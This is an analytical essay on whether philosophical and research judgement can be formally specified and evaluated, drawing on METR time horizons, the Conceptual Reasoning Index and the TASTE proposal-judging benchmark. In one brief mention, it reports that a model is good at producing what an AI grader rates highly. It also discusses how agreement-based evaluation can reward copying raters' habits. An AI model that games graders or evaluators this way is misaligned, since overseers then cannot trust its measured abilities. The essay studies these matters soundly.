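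Newcomb's problem is a good example. You can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box that holds $1,000. A very accurate predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. People who take only the closed box end up far richer on average. But the money is already in place, so taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. Philosophers have disagreed about what to do since 1969, though they mostly accept both calculations.

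An assistant that plans a family's holiday rarely has to answer a philosophical question, but one that plans a country's railways has to weigh small benefits to many passengers against large losses to a few, and the interests of today's passengers against those of passengers in 2080. If people hand decisions like these to AI, philosophical questions get more weight in the third measure even if their number stays the same.

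Dai's argument doesn't show that philosophy will always lack a test. Questions about motion and matter belonged to philosophy until people found experiments that could settle them.

### Informal ideas that became formulas

Several ideas that once looked too informal to define now have exact definitions. Before the 1930s, mathematicians could recognise a step-by-step method of calculation but couldn't define one. Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others then proposed definitions that looked very different but covered exactly the same functions. No proof can establish that a formal definition matches an informal idea, but this agreement persuaded nearly everyone that these definitions did.

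Definitions of better reasoning haven't converged in this way. Blackwell's order leaves most pairs of systems unranked, and the ranking by universal intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine.

Cryptography offers a more encouraging precedent. For centuries a cipher counted as secure if nobody had managed to break it, which is much like passing a benchmark. In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali replaced this with a definition. An attacker chooses two messages of equal length and receives an encrypted copy of one of them, which a coin flip selects. The cipher is secure if

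for every efficient attacker A: P(A identifies the message) ≤ 1/2 + ε,

where ε is negligibly small. The formula doesn't list the attacker's methods, so it still applies when somebody invents a new one. The designer of a cipher can face a cleverer opponent without having to predict what that opponent will try. The protection has limits, because the proofs rest on unproved assumptions about which calculations are hard, and the definition leaves out leaks such as response times.

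Verification is also getting easier, as Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries and the machine-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture show. This makes it worthwhile to specify more kinds of task, which raises s in the formula. AI systems can draft the specifications too, although the measurements that Tolmach and Klaus collected suggest that many drafts will be wrong. Wrong drafts are manageable if a person can recognise them, but they are much harder to manage for tasks where nobody can tell a good result from a bad one.

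### Checkable tasks and tasks that people must judge

If AI systems improve fastest where computers can check the answers, most new abilities may arrive with a specification. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures of progress and compared how well the curves predicted later results. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: a general index of capabilities, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The best description was one straight line for earlier models and another, roughly two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

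Epoch AI cautions that these three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easy to reward right answers in training. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up, but the study doesn't measure any tasks that are hard to check. Even the fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, is based on a programming test scored by computer, called WeirdML. It may have shown no acceleration because WeirdML allows only five submissions and no outside tools, or because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The study's results fit the idea that AI improves faster on tasks that are easier to check, but they don't really test it.

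METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the tasks behind this figure, adding some that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a doubling time of four months for the original tasks and continued exponential improvement in some abilities.

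Even when a task's answers can be checked, the size of an improvement has no formal specification. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of the human completion times. The horizon's doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's trend is good evidence that models are improving quickly, but weaker evidence of how much any one upgrade improved them.

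METR found models weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. Newsroom America describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers graded the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, though they graded newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

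METR's staff could tell that the designs weren't useful, so they had a standard they could apply, although nobody had formalised it. The result is evidence that the models were weak at a task people can judge, not that the task has no standard or that its standard could never be formalised.

A system that is weak at judgement has fewer unspecified kinds of reasoning, because tasks it can't do don't count among its abilities. The number rises when systems get good at these tasks. The risk also rises when people rely on a system for such tasks before it is good at them.

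### Testing philosophical reasoning

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, measured the kind of reasoning that concerns Dai. Sixty percent of a model's score on the index depends on how closely its ratings of arguments match those of experts. The test uses 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts on subjects such as decision theory and the risks of advanced AI. Consistency checks make up another 20% of the score, and 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory make up the rest.

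A score of 0 corresponds to guessing. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and the researchers estimate that a model could realistically score at most about 91. Scores have risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024 and show no sign of levelling off. This trend can't be compared directly with METR's doubling time because the two scales have different units. On the decision theory questions, Claude Fable 5 was right 98% of the time.

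These results weaken Dai's argument somewhat, since people can evidently test parts of philosophical reasoning. But no part of the index tests the hardest question. The consistency checks can't show which of several consistent positions is right. The ratings of arguments come almost entirely from one researcher, Emery Cooper, although where several people rated the same argument, agreement was high compared with the models. The multiple-choice questions all have right answers. In Newcomb's problem, for example, anyone can calculate that a person who takes only the closed box expects $990,000 if the predictor is right 99% of the time. Cooper and colleagues exclude from the index another 130 questions about a model's attitudes in decision theory, which is presumably where the question of how many boxes to take would belong.

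### Judging research proposals

Choosing what to study should count heavily, because months of later work depend on it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models can judge AI safety research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

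The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model gets the pair right if it prefers the same proposal as the researcher. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers, who hadn't discussed the proposals with that researcher, would agree 77% of the time.

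The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, chance can easily move a score by ten points, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

In mathematics, by contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems with checkable answers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that, in everyday use, the later GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted, and that it is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

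Some of the failures occurred because the models applied the wrong standard, which is different from being unable to apply the right one. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it agreed on only about 23% of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, far less than it would have by guessing. The instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models' explanations relied on the question anyway in 42% of these comparisons, and hiding it improved their scores by 17 percentage points.

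Another failure violates a requirement that is easy to state. A judge's preference between two proposals shouldn't depend on which comes first:

for all x and y: P(x is better, with x shown first) = P(x is better, with y shown first).

Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Order shouldn't affect which proposal a model prefers, so a developer can specify this part of research judgement and check it automatically, even without knowing which proposal is better.

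### Where the experts disagree

The models' low scores are weak evidence about whether good research judgement has a specification, and the researchers' own disagreements are better evidence. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on the better of two proposals 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was clear only among strongly confident verdicts after discussion, at 68%, and it rose further when a gap of two points was required. The benchmark excludes most comparisons, and on many of those the experts had no shared verdict for a model to match.

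Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to classify the causes of disagreement:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| One didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will carry over to new cases | 23% |
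| Different weights for importance, novelty and chances of success | 21% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Clearer writing and more careful reading could remove most of the disagreements in the first four rows, which make up 37% of the total. Experiments could eventually settle many of those in the fifth row. More time might also have helped, since each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Only about 20% of the disagreements came from differences over what makes a proposal good. If these proportions are typical, much of the disagreement that seems to come from lacking a standard actually comes from lacking information.

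### When a system becomes a better judge than the experts

Scoring a model by its agreement with experts works while the experts are better judges than the model. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert picks it with probability h, independently of the others. Two experts agree if they are both right or both wrong, which has the probability

h² + (1 − h)².

This equals 77% if h is about 87%. On the same assumptions, we can compare three possible judges:

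| Judge | Picks the better proposal | Agrees with a given expert |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the expert, with independent mistakes | 87% | 77% |
| Always right | 100% | 87% |
| Copies that expert's verdicts | 87% | 100% |

A gate based on agreement would accept an upgrade from the perfect judge to the copyist. It could also miss real progress, because going from expert level to perfection raises agreement by only ten points, and chance could produce a difference of that size in a test with 92 pairs.

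Real experts have read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes. This makes the problem worse, because shared mistakes increase the agreement between experts without making them right more often. If experts are right 75% of the time but agree with each other 77% of the time, a perfect judge will agree with them only 75% of the time and score below them.

Cooper and colleagues expect the best possible ratings of arguments to score about 85 out of 100, because the human ratings contain noise. A model that scored 95 would probably have learned the raters' habits.

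Chess programs overtook the best human players long ago, but people can still rank them by having them play each other. To rank two research proposals, a developer could carry out both projects and compare the findings. That takes months and a second budget, but it doesn't require an expert who judges proposals better than the model does. For many philosophical questions, no later result will show which answer was better.

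### The pace of new abilities

The gap between test scores and performance on ordinary work suggests that the work includes much that the tests leave out. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. This is one critic's calculation, and it doesn't isolate the effect of having no specification, because real projects also differ from benchmarks in other ways, such as missing background information.

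Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate of how fast people write specifications for tasks that lack them.

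The number of kinds of task that lack a formal specification has very probably grown, because models have improved at rating arguments and designing tests, and nobody has formalised either. Their share of what models can do may well have fallen, since the fastest measured gains are in mathematics and programming. Their weighted share depends mostly on which decisions people hand over to models. A company can keep that share low, however capable the model is, by letting the model write code while staff choose the projects.

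### Not yet specified, or impossible to specify

For a long time, researchers had no agreed measure of the ability to learn something unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, provides one by counting how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* recalls that the benchmark's designers expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels. "Learns quickly" now has a computable meaning for those games, but still not for a nurse's first week on a new ward. Even in games, developers need a harder test to detect further progress.

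Examples like this one show that something with no specification yet may get one later. The claim that something cannot be specified is much stronger, and mathematicians have proved it in some cases. In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true statements of arithmetic. A richer language can have such a formula, but no formula in the richer language picks out exactly that language's own truths.

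A proof of this kind needs an exact definition of a concept to show that some other language can't express it. Since "reasons better" has no exact definition, nobody can prove in this way that it will never have one. But people can prove that no definition satisfies a particular list of requirements, as Pettigrew did for measures of accuracy. Someone who still wants a definition then has to give up one of the requirements.

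For a planner with a finite number of possible requests and plans, a specification always exists in principle, such as a table showing which of any two plans is better for each request. Nobody could write out such a table, but a short formula might be equivalent to it, and people may yet find one.

The table assumes that each comparison has an answer. A family choosing between a fast train and a slower one with a sea view may have no settled preference, and the parents and children may disagree even after the trip. A more capable AI could predict what each of them will say, and the developer could write a rule for combining their answers. But that rule would decide which plan counts as better, and a different rule could favour the other train.
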